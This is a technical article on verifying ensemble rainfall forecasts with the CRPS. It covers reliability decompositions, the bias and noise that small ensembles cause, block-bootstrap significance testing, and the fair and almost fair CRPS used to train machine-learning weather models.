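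Ties affect the rank histogram too. A dry observation could take any of seven positions among the thirteen members, and the usual solution is to draw one at random.

### Recalibrating the whole distribution

Candille and Talagrand (2005) applied the general recipe directly, grouping occasions with identical forecast distributions and using the distribution of the observations in each group as the recalibrated forecast. This detects the cancelling errors that Hersbach's method misses, and Arnold and colleagues prefer it in theory. In practice, nearly every group contains a single occasion. The recalibrated forecast is then the observation and has a CRPS of zero, so miscalibration equals the whole CRPS, however good the forecast was. Merging similar forecasts into larger groups avoids this, but the result then depends on how the analyst chooses the groups.

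One can also decompose the Brier score at each threshold and integrate the terms over all thresholds. Arnold and colleagues recalibrate the probabilities with isotonic regression, which avoids choosing groups and requires only that a higher forecast probability never receives a lower recalibrated one. The analyst sorts the occasions by forecast probability, starts from the outcomes (0 or 1), and averages neighbouring values wherever they decrease, until none do. The results differ from Hersbach's. As Leutbecher notes, Hersbach's reliability term is not the integral of the Brier score's reliability term.

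The weakness of this method is that it treats each threshold separately. Suppose that only 0, 5 and 10 mm are possible and that the forecaster uses three forecasts equally often:

| Forecast probabilities of 0, 5 and 10 mm | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 40%, 10% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 50%, 40% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

All three forecasts are wrong, but their errors cancel in the Brier-based miscalibration. Two of them give a 25% chance of a dry day. The day is dry 10% of the time with one and 40% with the other, or 25% overall. The errors also cancel at 5 mm, so the Brier-based miscalibration is zero. Candille and Talagrand's measure of miscalibration is 0.15 mm, and that figure is meaningful because these forecasts do recur.

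Recalibrating each threshold separately can also produce impossible distributions, in which the cumulative probability falls as the threshold rises. Suppose a two-member ensemble forecasts 1 and 2 mm on a day with 3 mm of rain, and 0 and 3 mm on a dry day. For the dry day, the Brier-based method gives a recalibrated probability of 100% for at most 0.5 mm but only 50% for at most 1.5 mm.

Decomposing the quantile form instead of the integral form has the same kind of drawback, because each quantile level has its own recalibration and the recalibrated quantiles can cross. There is also no obvious reason to prefer thresholds to quantiles, although the answers differ. In the two-day example, with a mean CRPS of 1 mm, miscalibration is 0.5 mm by thresholds and 0.625 mm by quantiles. (Arnold and colleagues print 13/16 for the latter, because their quantile formula lacks the factor 2.)

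### The isotonic method

Arnold and colleagues designed a method to recalibrate whole distributions without needing exact repeats. It orders forecasts by wetness, where one forecast is wetter than another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every amount. The recalibrated forecasts are the set of distributions with the lowest mean CRPS for the observations, among all sets that keep the original forecasts in this order. The original forecasts and climatology repeated on every occasion both meet this condition, so neither can score better than the recalibrated forecasts, and miscalibration and discrimination can never be negative. In the example with three recurring forecasts, the isotonic miscalibration is 0.075 mm, half of Candille and Talagrand's value but no longer zero.

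The ordering is also the method's weakness. If one ensemble has a higher probability of exceeding 1 mm and another has a higher probability of exceeding 10 mm, neither counts as wetter, and the method does not constrain their recalibrated forecasts relative to each other. When few pairs are comparable, the recalibrated forecasts come close to the observations themselves, which is Candille and Talagrand's problem again. This happens in the two-day example, where the isotonic miscalibration is the full 1 mm. For continuous distributions, Arnold and colleagues reduce the problem by ignoring crossings far out in the tails, but for ensembles they use the method unchanged.

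For large data sets, the choice between the isotonic method and Hersbach's may depend on computing time. The isotonic method's computing time grows with the square of the number of forecasts, so Arnold and colleagues suggest using it for fewer than about 100,000 forecasts. They consider Hersbach's method, whose computing time grows linearly, a viable option for larger samples.

### One rainfall forecast, five reliability figures

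Arnold and colleagues compared the methods on one-day forecasts of 24-hour rainfall at Frankfurt airport, made by the 52-member ECMWF ensemble. The mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty 1.21 mm. They report the miscalibration terms; the discrimination terms below follow as MCB + UNC − CRPS. (One formula in their paper has these signs reversed, which would make every discrimination term negative.)

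| Method | Miscalibration (mm) | Discrimination (mm) | Miscalibration as share of CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Hersbach | 0.08 | 0.54 | 11% |
| Brier-based | 0.16 | 0.62 | 21% |
| Quantile-based | 0.18 | 0.64 | 24% |
| Isotonic | 0.34 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Candille and Talagrand | 0.75 | 1.21 | 100% |

The forecasts and observations are the same in every row. A reader who saw only "reliability 0.08 mm" would conclude that recalibration could hardly improve this ensemble, while one who saw 0.34 mm would expect it to remove almost half of the error. A published reliability figure therefore means little without the name of the method, and figures from different methods are not comparable. The sample determines the overall gain over climatology, which is the uncertainty minus the CRPS and is 0.46 mm in every row. This gain equals discrimination minus miscalibration, so changing the method changes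 both terms by the same amount.

Mathematically, Candille and Talagrand's miscalibration is always at least as large as the isotonic one, which is always at least as large as both the Brier-based and quantile-based ones. Hersbach's has no fixed place in this order. It is the smallest in Frankfurt, but for wine-quality predictions in the same paper it is 0.08, above the isotonic value of 0.072.

None of the five figures is the improvement a forecaster could achieve. Hersbach's term can be too low because errors cancel. The isotonic term is likely to be too high because the method fits and scores its recalibrated forecasts on the same observations. Even a perfectly reliable system would show some miscalibration in a finite sample, and an ensemble with few members would show more.

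### What postprocessing changed

A more practical test is to correct the forecasts using past data and score them on later data. Arnold and colleagues did this with several statistical postprocessing methods, for forecasts one to five days ahead in Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. They fitted the methods on data from 2007 to 2014, evaluated them on data from 2015 and 2016, and decomposed the scores with the isotonic method.

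Postprocessing improved the CRPS considerably. The raw ensemble discriminated very well but was poorly calibrated. Two of the methods, ensemble model output statistics and heteroscedastic censored logistic regression, fit a distribution of fixed shape to each forecast and kept discrimination high. Bayesian model averaging and isotonic distributional regression allow more flexible shapes, and their forecasts were better calibrated but discriminated less well. For all forecasts, the CRPS rose with lead time because discrimination fell.

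Part of the contrast between the raw and postprocessed forecasts may be an artefact of the isotonic method. Pairs of ensembles that the method cannot order raise the miscalibration and discrimination terms by the same amount, so a system with many such pairs will seem both less reliable and more discriminating than it is. These pairs do not affect the comparison of total CRPS.

### Attributing a change to bias, spread or error

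A developer whose new model version has a worse CRPS needs to know what to fix, and a reliability term does not distinguish a bias from a wrong spread. Leutbecher and Haiden built a diagnostic tool at ECMWF for this purpose. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, approximate the forecasts and observations with normal distributions and summarise them in three numbers:

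- ε, the standard deviation of the error of the ensemble mean;
- s, the standard deviation of the ensemble divided by ε (the spread-error ratio);
- b, the average error of the ensemble mean, or bias, divided by ε.

The expected CRPS is then

$$C=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\pi}}\left[\sqrt{2+2s^2}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2+2s^2}\right)+\sqrt{\pi}\,b\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{b}{\sqrt{2+2s^2}}\right)-s\right],$$

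where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. For a reliable ensemble, b is 0 and s is 1, the bracket equals 1, and C is ε/√π. The excess of C over ε/√π is the miscalibration, which in this approximation can come only from bias or a wrong spread. To explain a change between two model versions, the tool replaces the old values with the new ones, first ε, then s, then b, and records how much C changes at each step. The three changes add up exactly to the total, although a different order of replacement would generally give somewhat different shares.

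Leutbecher and Haiden applied the tool to an upgrade of the ECMWF model that made the CRPS for tropical temperature at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up, several percent worse. It attributed 86% of the deterioration to bias, 14% to larger errors of the ensemble mean and less than 0.1% to spread. The bias had changed by less than 0.1 K, but that was enough to worsen the score because the bias was already about as large as the standard deviation of the error.

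The approximation worked well for the upper-air variables on which Leutbecher and Haiden tested it. Rainfall, with its many zeros and occasional very large amounts, is much further from a normal distribution, so anyone using it for rain should first check that C reproduces the actual change in CRPS.

The formula also shows that tuning an ensemble on its raw CRPS can give it too much spread. If the bias is as large as ε (b = 1), the score is lowest when s is about 1.47, because extra spread partly compensates for the bias. Removing the bias then leaves the ensemble with nearly 50% too much spread and a CRPS about 4.5% higher than with the correct spread. Leutbecher and Haiden therefore recommend that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts when they adjust the spread.

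## What does having only thirteen members do to the score?

A small ensemble makes the standard CRPS too high on average, and averaging over more days does not remove this bias. The forecaster can instead apply a correction or compare ensembles of equal size. A small ensemble also adds random error to the mean CRPS, but averaging over more days reduces that error.

Both effects concern members that are a sample from a wider predictive distribution, as in most weather ensembles.

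### The size of the bias

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, derived the bias for exchangeable members. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, gives a shorter derivation from the kernel form. Let Y be the observation, let X₁ and X₂ be two different members, and let D = E|X₁ − X₂| be their average distance. Exchangeability means that every member has the same expected distance to the observation and that every pair of different members has the same expected distance D. The double sum in the spread term has M² distances. M of them pair a member with itself and equal zero, and the other M(M − 1) average D. Hence

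$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{CRPS}_M=\mathbb{E}|X_1-Y|-\frac{M-1}{2M}\,D=C_\infty+\frac{D}{2M},\qquad C_\infty=\mathbb{E}|X_1-Y|-\frac{D}{2}.$$

C∞ is the expected score with an unlimited number of members. With thirteen members, 13 of the 169 distances are zero because they are between a member and itself, so the spread term is on average one thirteenth smaller than in C∞.

In a reliable ensemble, the observation behaves like one more member, so E|X₁ − Y| also equals D. Then C∞ is D/2, and the expected score is (1 + 1/M) times C∞.

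| Members | Expected CRPS, unlimited ensemble = 1 | Excess over unlimited | Difference from 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 100% | +96.1% |
| 2 | 1.500 | 50% | +47.1% |
| 4 | 1.250 | 25% | +22.5% |
| 8 | 1.125 | 12.5% | +10.3% |
| 13 | 1.077 | 7.7% | +5.6% |
| 20 | 1.050 | 5% | +2.9% |
| 50 | 1.020 | 2% | 0 |
| 100 | 1.010 | 1% | −1.0% |

A thirteen-member system appears 5.6% worse than an equally good fifty-member one. For other pairs of sizes, Leutbecher's *How many ensemble members are desirable?* gives the percentage change in the score from M₁ to M₂ members as 100(M₁ − M₂)/[M₂(M₁ + 1)].

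Real ensembles are not perfectly reliable, but the factor 1 + 1/M still describes them fairly well. Leutbecher tested it with a 200-member run of the ECMWF model for the summer of 2016, using the full set and subsets of 2 to 100 members. The test covered four upper-air variables outside the tropics at 15 lead times. Fifty members scored about 2% worse than an unlimited ensemble would, and 200 members about 0.5% worse, as the formula predicts. The test did not include rainfall, for which the general formula, C∞ + D/(2M), is safer because it does not assume a reliable ensemble.

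### Why the standard score favours too little spread

The bias D/(2M) is proportional to the average distance between members, so an ensemble with less spread has a smaller penalty. In the running example, the thirteen members are on average 456/156 = 2.92 mm apart, so the estimated penalty is 2.92/26 = 0.11 mm. Halving every member's forecast would halve the penalty, regardless of how much rain fell.

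The effect is clearest with a one-member ensemble. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event with a 25% chance of occurring. If the member forecasts the event at random with the correct 25% chance, the average Brier score is 3/8. If it never forecasts the event, the average is 1/4, which is a better score even though the forecast is overconfident.

The incentive weakens with more members but does not vanish. Suppose the observations and members follow normal distributions with the same mean, and the observations have a standard deviation of 1. The expected standard CRPS is then lowest when the members have a standard deviation of k/√(2 − k²), where k = 1 − 1/M. Ferro reports the values for two, four and eight members, and the formula gives the other two values.

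| Members | Standard deviation with the lowest expected standard CRPS |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.79 |
| 13 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

With thirteen members, any standard deviation between 0.73 and 1 gives a better expected standard CRPS than the correct value of 1. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.86 lowers the expected score by only 0.5%, and the same reduction makes the expected score of an unlimited ensemble 0.5% worse.

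The effect on rare events is stronger. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, points out that, for an event with a 1% chance and fifty members, the average Brier score is best if no member ever forecasts the event. With M members, the same is true of any event with a chance of up to 1/(2M), which is about 3.8% for thirteen members. Because the CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, thirteen independent members get their lowest expected standard CRPS when they are drawn from a distribution that omits the wettest 3.8% of possible outcomes, which are the ones that matter to a user worried about floods.

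Standard scores from small test ensembles can therefore mislead developers about which configuration is better. Leutbecher compared three configurations of the ECMWF ensemble with fifty members and again with only four or two, and warned of this problem.

### Converting a score to another ensemble size

The same algebra predicts what an ensemble would have scored with a different number of members. If C_M is the expected standard CRPS with M members, the value with K members is

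$$C_K=C_M-\frac{K-M}{2KM}\,D .$$

To estimate D, the analyst averages the distances between all pairs of different members on each day, then averages over the days. As K grows, the converted score approaches the fair CRPS. On the day with 4 mm of rain, the thirteen-member ensemble scored 1.728 mm. Converting to fifty members subtracts 0.083 mm and gives 1.645 mm, although a conversion based on a single day is very uncertain.

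D cannot be estimated from a single forecast. Ferro and colleagues give an alternative that still works in that case, but only if the ensemble is reliable. It multiplies the score by M(K + 1)/[K(M + 1)], where M is the current number of members and K is the target number. For an adjustment from thirteen members to fifty, the factor is 0.947.

The general conversion assumes that the statistics of forecasts and observations are stable over time and that the members are exchangeable, including any that the larger ensemble would add. Ferro and colleagues note that exchangeable members may be correlated, provided that all pairs are equally correlated. Without exchangeability, nothing is known about how additional members would behave, so no general formula exists.

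An ensemble can break this assumption in easily overlooked ways. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* (2019) combines ECMWF forecasts at two resolutions. In one test, each high-resolution member started from the same initial state as one low-resolution member, so the forecasts in each pair were closer together than those of unpaired members. Converting scores from two members at each resolution to forty then gave biased results for forecasts up to six days ahead. The bias disappeared when the members met the exchangeability conditions. An ensemble whose members use different versions of the model physics has a similar problem, because each version may have its own bias.

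When conversion is unsafe, the larger ensemble can be cut to the size of the smaller one. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 10-member ECMWF ensemble with a 200-member ensemble whose members are not exchangeable, because they were built by perturbing ten regression forecasts. The study reduces the 200 members to ten evenly spaced quantiles, which represent a distribution much better than ten random members do. For a uniform distribution, ten such quantiles raise the expected CRPS by only 0.5%, against 10% for ten random members. The comparison therefore still favours the larger ensemble, and a random subset would have been fairer.

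Developers differ on whether to use the fair CRPS. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses it because its rainfall products have different numbers of members. *GenCast* (2023), which describes a generative weather model, keeps the standard CRPS because the model starts from a limited set of initial states. A larger ensemble would have to reuse them, which the fair CRPS does not take into account. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also uses the standard version, partly because it reflects the forecasts that users receive, and adds that the choice matters little with about fifty members. The bias is then only about 2%, but with thirteen members it is 7.7%, which is too much to ignore in a comparison with a larger ensemble.

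### Effects on reliability and skill scores

A small ensemble can look unreliable even if nothing is wrong with the model. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and each of thirteen members independently forecasts rain with a 30% chance, whatever the weather. By chance, the share of wet members may be 1/13 (8%) on one day and 7/13 (54%) on another, but rain follows 30% of the time in both cases, so the forecasts look overconfident. Ferro and colleagues show that, over many days, almost all of the resulting inflation in the Brier score is in the reliability term. Here the inflation is 0.3 × 0.7/13 = 0.016. With only ninety days, chance adds about 0.020 more to the reliability term and 0.018 to the resolution term.

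That result applies to forecasts with no skill, which have no resolution to lose. If instead the true chance of rain is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100% across days, and each member forecasts rain with that day's probability, having only thirteen members raises the expected Brier score by 0.0128. Only 0.0017 of this increase is in the reliability term. The other 0.0111 is lost resolution, because days with different chances of rain often get the same number of wet members. The split between reliability and resolution also depends on the decomposition method. If the thirteen members and the observation are independent draws from one uniform distribution, Hersbach's method assigns only about 14% of the increase in the CRPS to reliability, and the rest makes the resolution negative.

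Having few members also lowers the skill score relative to climatology, because climatology, used as a complete distribution, is equivalent to an ensemble of unlimited size and its score is not inflated. If a reliable ensemble would have a skill score of S with unlimited members, its expected scores with M members give a skill score of S − (1 − S)/M. With thirteen members, this is negative whenever S is below 1/14, or about 7%. An ensemble with a true skill of 5% would score −2.3%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that climatology was the better forecast. Skill this low is most likely at long lead times.

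Ferro and colleagues credit earlier work by Müller and others with the remedy, which is to compare the ensemble with a random climatological ensemble of the same size. The random ensemble's expected CRPS is the climatological score multiplied by 1 + 1/M. A reliable ensemble's expected CRPS is inflated by the same factor, so the factor cancels in the ratio and leaves the true skill score.

### How noisy is the score?

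Zamo and Naveau measured the noise by simulation, using a standard normal distribution for both forecasts and observations so they knew the exact CRPS. In their first experiment, they fixed the observation at −0.084, where the exact score is 0.237, and drew 1,000 random ensembles of each size. Errors of 10% still occurred with several hundred members. For the fair CRPS, the middle half of the errors spanned more than ±10% with fewer than 50 members, about ±7% with 100 and about ±4% with 300.

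This is the usual square-root law, since 7/√3 is about 4, although they describe it as poor scaling. By the same law, the range for thirteen members is about ±19%. The percentages are high partly because the observation was close to the forecast median, where the CRPS is small. Even so, we can learn little about the underlying forecast from a small ensemble's score on a single day.

In the second experiment, Zamo and Naveau let the observation vary and averaged the scores of up to 1,000 cases. With ten members, the mean standard CRPS stabilised only after more than 300 cases, at a value above the exact one. The mean fair CRPS was closer to the exact value, even with small ensembles and few cases. They report the same behaviour for eight other families of distributions and for forecasts that differ from the truth.

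The expected fair CRPS is the same for two members as for two hundred, because the average distance between different members has the expected value D for any exchangeable ensemble of two or more. Zamo and Naveau's remark that the fair CRPS is unbiased only with more than about twenty members is therefore misleading. They themselves prove that the standard CRPS exceeds the fair one by exactly the fair spread term divided by M, for every ensemble and every observation.

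A likely explanation is that their graphs show intervals rather than means. With two members, the fair CRPS is exactly zero whenever the observation lies between them, which happened about half the time in the first experiment. The typical score is then far below the average, although the average is correct. Their wind forecasts from a 21-member Canadian ensemble support the algebra, because the yearly mean of the fair CRPS hardly changed between 2 and 21 members. With all 21 members, the mean standard CRPS for 2011 was about 0.75 m/s and the mean fair CRPS was about 0.70 m/s.

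### Comparing two systems on the same days

For a single system, most of the noise in the score comes from the weather. If the members and the observation are independent draws from the same normal distribution, the CRPS of an unlimited ensemble varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 72% of its mean. For the fair CRPS with thirteen members, the figure is 78%. Over 100 independent cases, the standard error of the mean score is therefore about 7% of the mean for the unlimited ensemble and 8% for thirteen members.

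This noise can easily exceed the bias. Ferro gives scores for two seasonal rainfall forecasts, in millimetres per month:

| Forecast | Standard CRPS | Fair CRPS | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 51 | 49 | 8.8 |
| Météo-France | 42 | 39 | 6.5 |

The correction is 2 or 3 mm, well below the standard errors, and Ferro notes that it does not change the ranking of the two forecasts.

Much of the weather noise cancels if the analyst subtracts one system's score from the other's on each day and averages the differences. A day that is hard to predict usually raises both scores. What remains includes the luck of drawing particular members, so ensemble size matters more here. Take two equally good systems with independent members in the normal example. The number of independent cases needed for the standard error of the difference to fall to 2.5% of the mean score, so that a 5% difference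 would be twice its standard error, is approximately:

| Comparison | Independent cases needed |
|---|---|
| Thirteen members each, different days | 2,000 |
| Thirteen members each, same days | 320 |
| Fifty members each, same days | 80 |

Significance testing does not remove the bias. If one system has thirteen members and the other fifty, enough cases will make the spurious 5.6% difference in the standard CRPS statistically significant. A significance test shows only that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the analyst has to account for ensemble size first.

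### Why grid cells and days are not separate cases

A rainfall map with 10,000 grid cells provides far fewer than 10,000 independent cases, because if every member puts a storm in the wrong place, the scores are poor in hundreds of neighbouring cells at once. If the correlation between the scores in any two cells averages 0.05, the mean over 10,000 cells is only as precise as the mean of about 20 independent values, and a finer grid would hardly help. Scores from nearby days are also correlated, because a weather system or persistent pattern can affect several forecasts in a row. Treating all these values as independent makes the standard error far too small.

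The usual remedy is a block bootstrap, which works as follows.

1. For each date, average each system's score over the map and subtract one average from the other. This leaves one difference per date.
2. Divide the dates into blocks of several consecutive days.
3. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original, and calculate its mean difference.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the means is the confidence interval.

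Averaging over the map first prevents neighbouring cells from counting as separate evidence, and drawing whole blocks preserves the dependence between nearby days. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Atmospheric Super-Resolution from Heterogeneous In Situ Observations through Composable Interfaces*, apply this method to 16-member ensembles from a generative model that reconstructs the state of the atmosphere. They tested whether aircraft and surface observations improve reconstructions based on weather balloons, using 723 times in 2020, mostly 12 hours apart. Because successive times can belong to the same weather system, they drew 14-day blocks. The added observations lowered the CRPS over a region covering the contiguous United States by 9.98% (95% interval 9.57 to 10.40%). Using the fair CRPS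 changed the average improvements by at most 0.10 percentage points, because the ensembles were the same size and most of the bias cancelled in the percentage.

The right block length depends on how long the dependence lasts and how much data there is. The ECMWF study of two resolutions used three-day blocks for 92 summer days. Using 14-day blocks would have left only six or seven blocks, too few for a reliable interval. If a weather pattern lasts for weeks, three-day blocks may be too short, which would make the interval too narrow.

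That study also shows what a smaller ensemble costs in a carefully designed comparison. It compared several mixtures of high- and low-resolution members with a fifty-member reference, for temperature forecasts up to 15 days ahead. With the full ensembles, 85% of the differences in CRPS were significant. Using a few members of each kind and converting the scores to full size gave these results:

| Members of each kind | Share of differences that were significant |
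|---|---|
| 8 | 83% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 2 | 57% |

Using eight members of each kind took about a tenth of the computing time and ranked the differences much as the full ensembles did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Keeping the full ensembles and testing fewer days, for the same saving in computing time, gave a rank correlation below 0.8. The converted scores were less accurate for 24-hour rainfall than for temperature, with ordinary correlations with the full-ensemble differences of 0.87 and 0.99 respectively. *Predictive verification for the design of partially exchangeable multi-model ensembles* still finds that cutting members does less harm than cutting days for rainfall too. A developer limited to a fixed number of model runs should therefore usually choose fewer members and more dates, provided that the members are exchangeable and the scores are adjusted for ensemble size.

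## What does the fair CRPS correct, and when does it fail?

The fair CRPS removes the bias that a small ensemble gives the standard CRPS, and with it the advantage of having too little spread. It changes only the divisor of the spread term, from M² to M(M − 1):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{fair}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}|x_i-y|\;-\;\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j| .$$

The last sum again covers all ordered pairs of members, but the zero distances between each member and itself no longer pull down the average. For the thirteen rainfall members, the distances still sum to 456 mm, but the divisor is 2 × 13 × 12 = 312 instead of 338. The spread term rises from 1.349 to 1.462 mm, and on the day with 4 mm of rain

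$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{fair}}=\frac{40}{13}-\frac{456}{312}=\frac{21}{13}\approx 1.615\ \text{mm},$$

compared with a standard CRPS of 1.728 mm. The same members score 0.538 mm instead of 0.651 mm on a dry day. The difference is the same on any day, 0.112 mm, which is the small-ensemble penalty estimated earlier.

### What makes a score fair

Ferro defines fairness for ensembles whose members are independent random draws from a distribution p. If the observation comes from a distribution q, a score is fair when its expected value over both the members and the observation is best at p = q, whatever q is. It is strictly fair if no other p does as well. Fairness is therefore propriety applied to the distribution from which the members are drawn. In the normal example of the previous section, the expected fair CRPS is best at the correct standard deviation of 1 for any ensemble of two or more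 members.

The definition assumes that the members are random draws. Ferro points out that forecasters who are free to choose the values have no incentive to draw them at random, whatever the score. For any score and any belief about the weather, some set of values has the best expected score, and issuing that set is at least as good as drawing one at random.

### Counting pairs of members

At a given rainfall amount z, call a member wrong if it lies on the other side of z from the observation. If k of the M members are wrong, the squared gap in the integral form of the standard CRPS is k²/M². The fair CRPS subtracts a little more spread at each z, namely k(M − k)/[M²(M − 1)], which leaves

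$$\frac{k^2}{M^2}-\frac{k(M-k)}{M^2(M-1)}=\frac{k(k-1)}{M(M-1)} .$$

This is the probability that two different members, picked at random, are both wrong. The standard CRPS has the same interpretation except that the second pick may be the same member again. Both scores add up these probabilities over all rainfall amounts. For the day with 4 mm:

| Rainfall (mm) | Wrong members | Width (mm) | Standard contribution (mm) | Fair contribution (mm) |
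|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6 | 1 | 36/169 | 30/156 |
| 1 to 2 | 8 | 1 | 64/169 | 56/156 |
| 2 to 3 | 9 | 1 | 81/169 | 72/156 |
| 3 to 4 | 10 | 1 | 100/169 | 90/156 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 | 2 | 8/169 | 4/156 |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 3 | 3/169 | 0 |
| Total | | | 292/169 = 1.728 | 252/156 = 1.615 |

We can also calculate the fair CRPS from the pairs, without thresholds. A pair with one member on each side of the observation scores zero. Any other pair scores the distance from the observation to its nearer member. The fair CRPS is the average over all pairs, here 126 mm divided by 78 pairs. Because no pair scores below zero, the fair CRPS is never negative, even though it subtracts a larger spread term than the standard CRPS does.

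### A lone wrong member costs nothing

The last row before the total shows a weakness. When only one member is wrong, k(k − 1) is zero, so the error does not affect the fair CRPS. Suppose twelve members are dry, the thirteenth forecasts 50 mm, and no rain falls. The standard CRPS is 50/169 = 0.296 mm. The fair CRPS is zero, the same as for thirteen dry members, and would still be zero if the thirteenth member had forecast 500 mm.

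Raising the highest member does not change the fair CRPS if that member already exceeds the observation. On the day with 4 mm of rain, changing the 9 mm member to 90 mm raises the standard CRPS from 1.728 to 2.207 mm but leaves the fair CRPS at 1.615 mm. This weakness is usually described by its extreme case, in which one member is unconstrained when all the others equal the observation.

Every other fair score has the same problem. Ferro explains why with a rare event. If the event has a 1% chance and each of thirteen members forecasts it with a 1% chance, exactly one member gives a false alarm on about 11% of days, while the event happens on only 1%. Members that never forecast the event would avoid all these false alarms. If a lone false alarm carried any penalty, the benefit of avoiding it would outweigh the loss from missing the event, provided the event was rare enough. A fair score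 must not reward ensembles for leaving out rare events, so its penalty for a lone false alarm has to be zero.

Ferro also shows that very small ensembles leave little choice of fair score. For a yes-or-no event and two or three members, the pair probability is the only fair score that treats "yes" and "no" alike and runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a completely wrong one. Larger ensembles allow other fair scores, but none of them penalizes a lone wrong member.

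This weakness averages out over many days if the members are independent. Suppose it is certain to stay dry and each member independently has a 1 in 13 chance of forecasting 50 mm. On many days only one member does so and the fair CRPS is zero, but on others two or more do and it is positive. The expected fair CRPS is (1/13)² × 50 = 0.296 mm, which is exactly the CRPS of the faulty distribution from which the members are drawn. If the system instead always produced exactly one false alarm, each member would be wrong just as often, but the fair CRPS would be zero every day. A single day's fair CRPS therefore does not reliably show whether the ensemble contained an absurd member, and even the long-run average is misleading if the members are not independent.

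### The almost fair CRPS

The weakness matters more when developers use the score to train a model, because training uses very few members. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning weather model that ECMWF trained in this way. For each training date, several copies of the model make a forecast, each with its own random noise. The training procedure scores these forecasts as an ensemble and adjusts the model to lower the score. The version with a grid spacing of about 1° used four members, and the 0.25° version used two, to save computing time.

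With two members on the same side of the observation, the fair CRPS depends only on the nearer one, so that case gives the training procedure no information about the other. Lang and colleagues add that machine-learning models commonly train with reduced numerical precision, which can make the problem more likely. Their remedy is to mix in a little of the standard score:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{almost\ fair}}=\alpha\,\mathrm{CRPS}_{\mathrm{fair}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CRPS}.$$

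They set α to 0.95. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026) uses the same value for the baseline in its comparison of training scores.

To limit rounding errors, Lang and colleagues calculate the almost fair CRPS pair by pair:

$$\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\Bigl(|x_j-y|+|x_k-y|-(1-\varepsilon)\,|x_j-x_k|\Bigr),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{1-\alpha}{M}.$$

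No term in this sum can be negative, because the distance between two members is never greater than the sum of their distances to the observation. The ordinary kernel form subtracts one large total from another, which is less accurate in low-precision arithmetic.

On the day with 4 mm of rain, the thirteen members have an almost fair CRPS of 1.621 mm. A lone false alarm of 50 mm on a dry day now scores 0.015 mm with thirteen members and 0.625 mm with two. The penalty is small, but minimizing it during training pulls the stray member back.

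A small bias towards too little spread remains. With α = 0.95 it is one twentieth of the bias in the standard CRPS, so two training members are equivalent on average to forty under the standard score. In the normal example with two members, the standard deviation with the best expected score is 0.95, compared with 0.38 under the standard CRPS and a correct value of 1.

The plain fair CRPS can also work as a training score. Google DeepMind used it to train the model in *WeatherNext 3*, with two forecasts per case, and the model produces skilful ensembles. The almost fair version is better seen as an optional safeguard that adds little computation.

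### Why independence matters

The fair CRPS requires ensemble members to be independent given the information available when the forecast starts, so that knowing one member's error reveals nothing about another's. Members can still be correlated across many days, because they all depend on the same day's weather, without violating this requirement.

This requirement is stricter than the exchangeability needed to convert a score to another ensemble size. If members are exchangeable but correlated, the fair CRPS still correctly estimates the score of an unlimited number of such members, but the true distribution may no longer get the best score.

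Ferro shows that a different correction can sometimes restore fairness. For a yes-or-no event, suppose every pair of members has the same known correlation c, regardless of the event's probability. The amount subtracted from the Brier score must then be multiplied by 1 + cM/(1 − c). With thirteen members and a correlation of only 0.1, this factor is 2.44. For another form of dependence between two members, Ferro proves that the only fair scores are those that ignore the forecast.

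In practice nobody knows the correlation, and estimating it from the same ensemble makes the score unfair again. Ferro therefore suggests scoring ensembles according to how people use them. If users treat the members as a random sample, the ordinary fair CRPS is still a sensible choice, even when the members are only approximately independent.

### Members that postprocessing has linked

Statistical postprocessing often makes ensemble members dependent on each other, because many methods adjust each member using the mean or spread of the whole ensemble. Roberts works out the consequences for a simple case in which each observation is a predictable part plus random noise, and each member is the same predictable part plus its own noise. The predictable part and the two noise terms each have a standard deviation of 1. The raw ensemble is perfectly reliable, so it needs no correction.

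The postprocessing method multiplies the ensemble mean by b and each member's deviation from that mean by c. No change means b = c = 1. Roberts derives the values that minimise the expected fair CRPS:

$$b=\frac{M}{M+1},\qquad c=\frac{M}{\sqrt{(M-1)(M-2)}}\sqrt{\frac{M+2}{M+1}} .$$

For standard deviations of 1 and thirteen members, b is 0.93 and c is 1.17, so the method shrinks the ensemble mean and spreads the members farther apart.

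In a two-member ensemble, for example, the members always lie at equal distances on either side of their mean. If c is very large, the observation nearly always falls between them, and the fair CRPS is nearly always zero. The score therefore keeps improving as c grows, and no value of c is best. This would not happen with independent members, because both would often fall on the same side of the observation.

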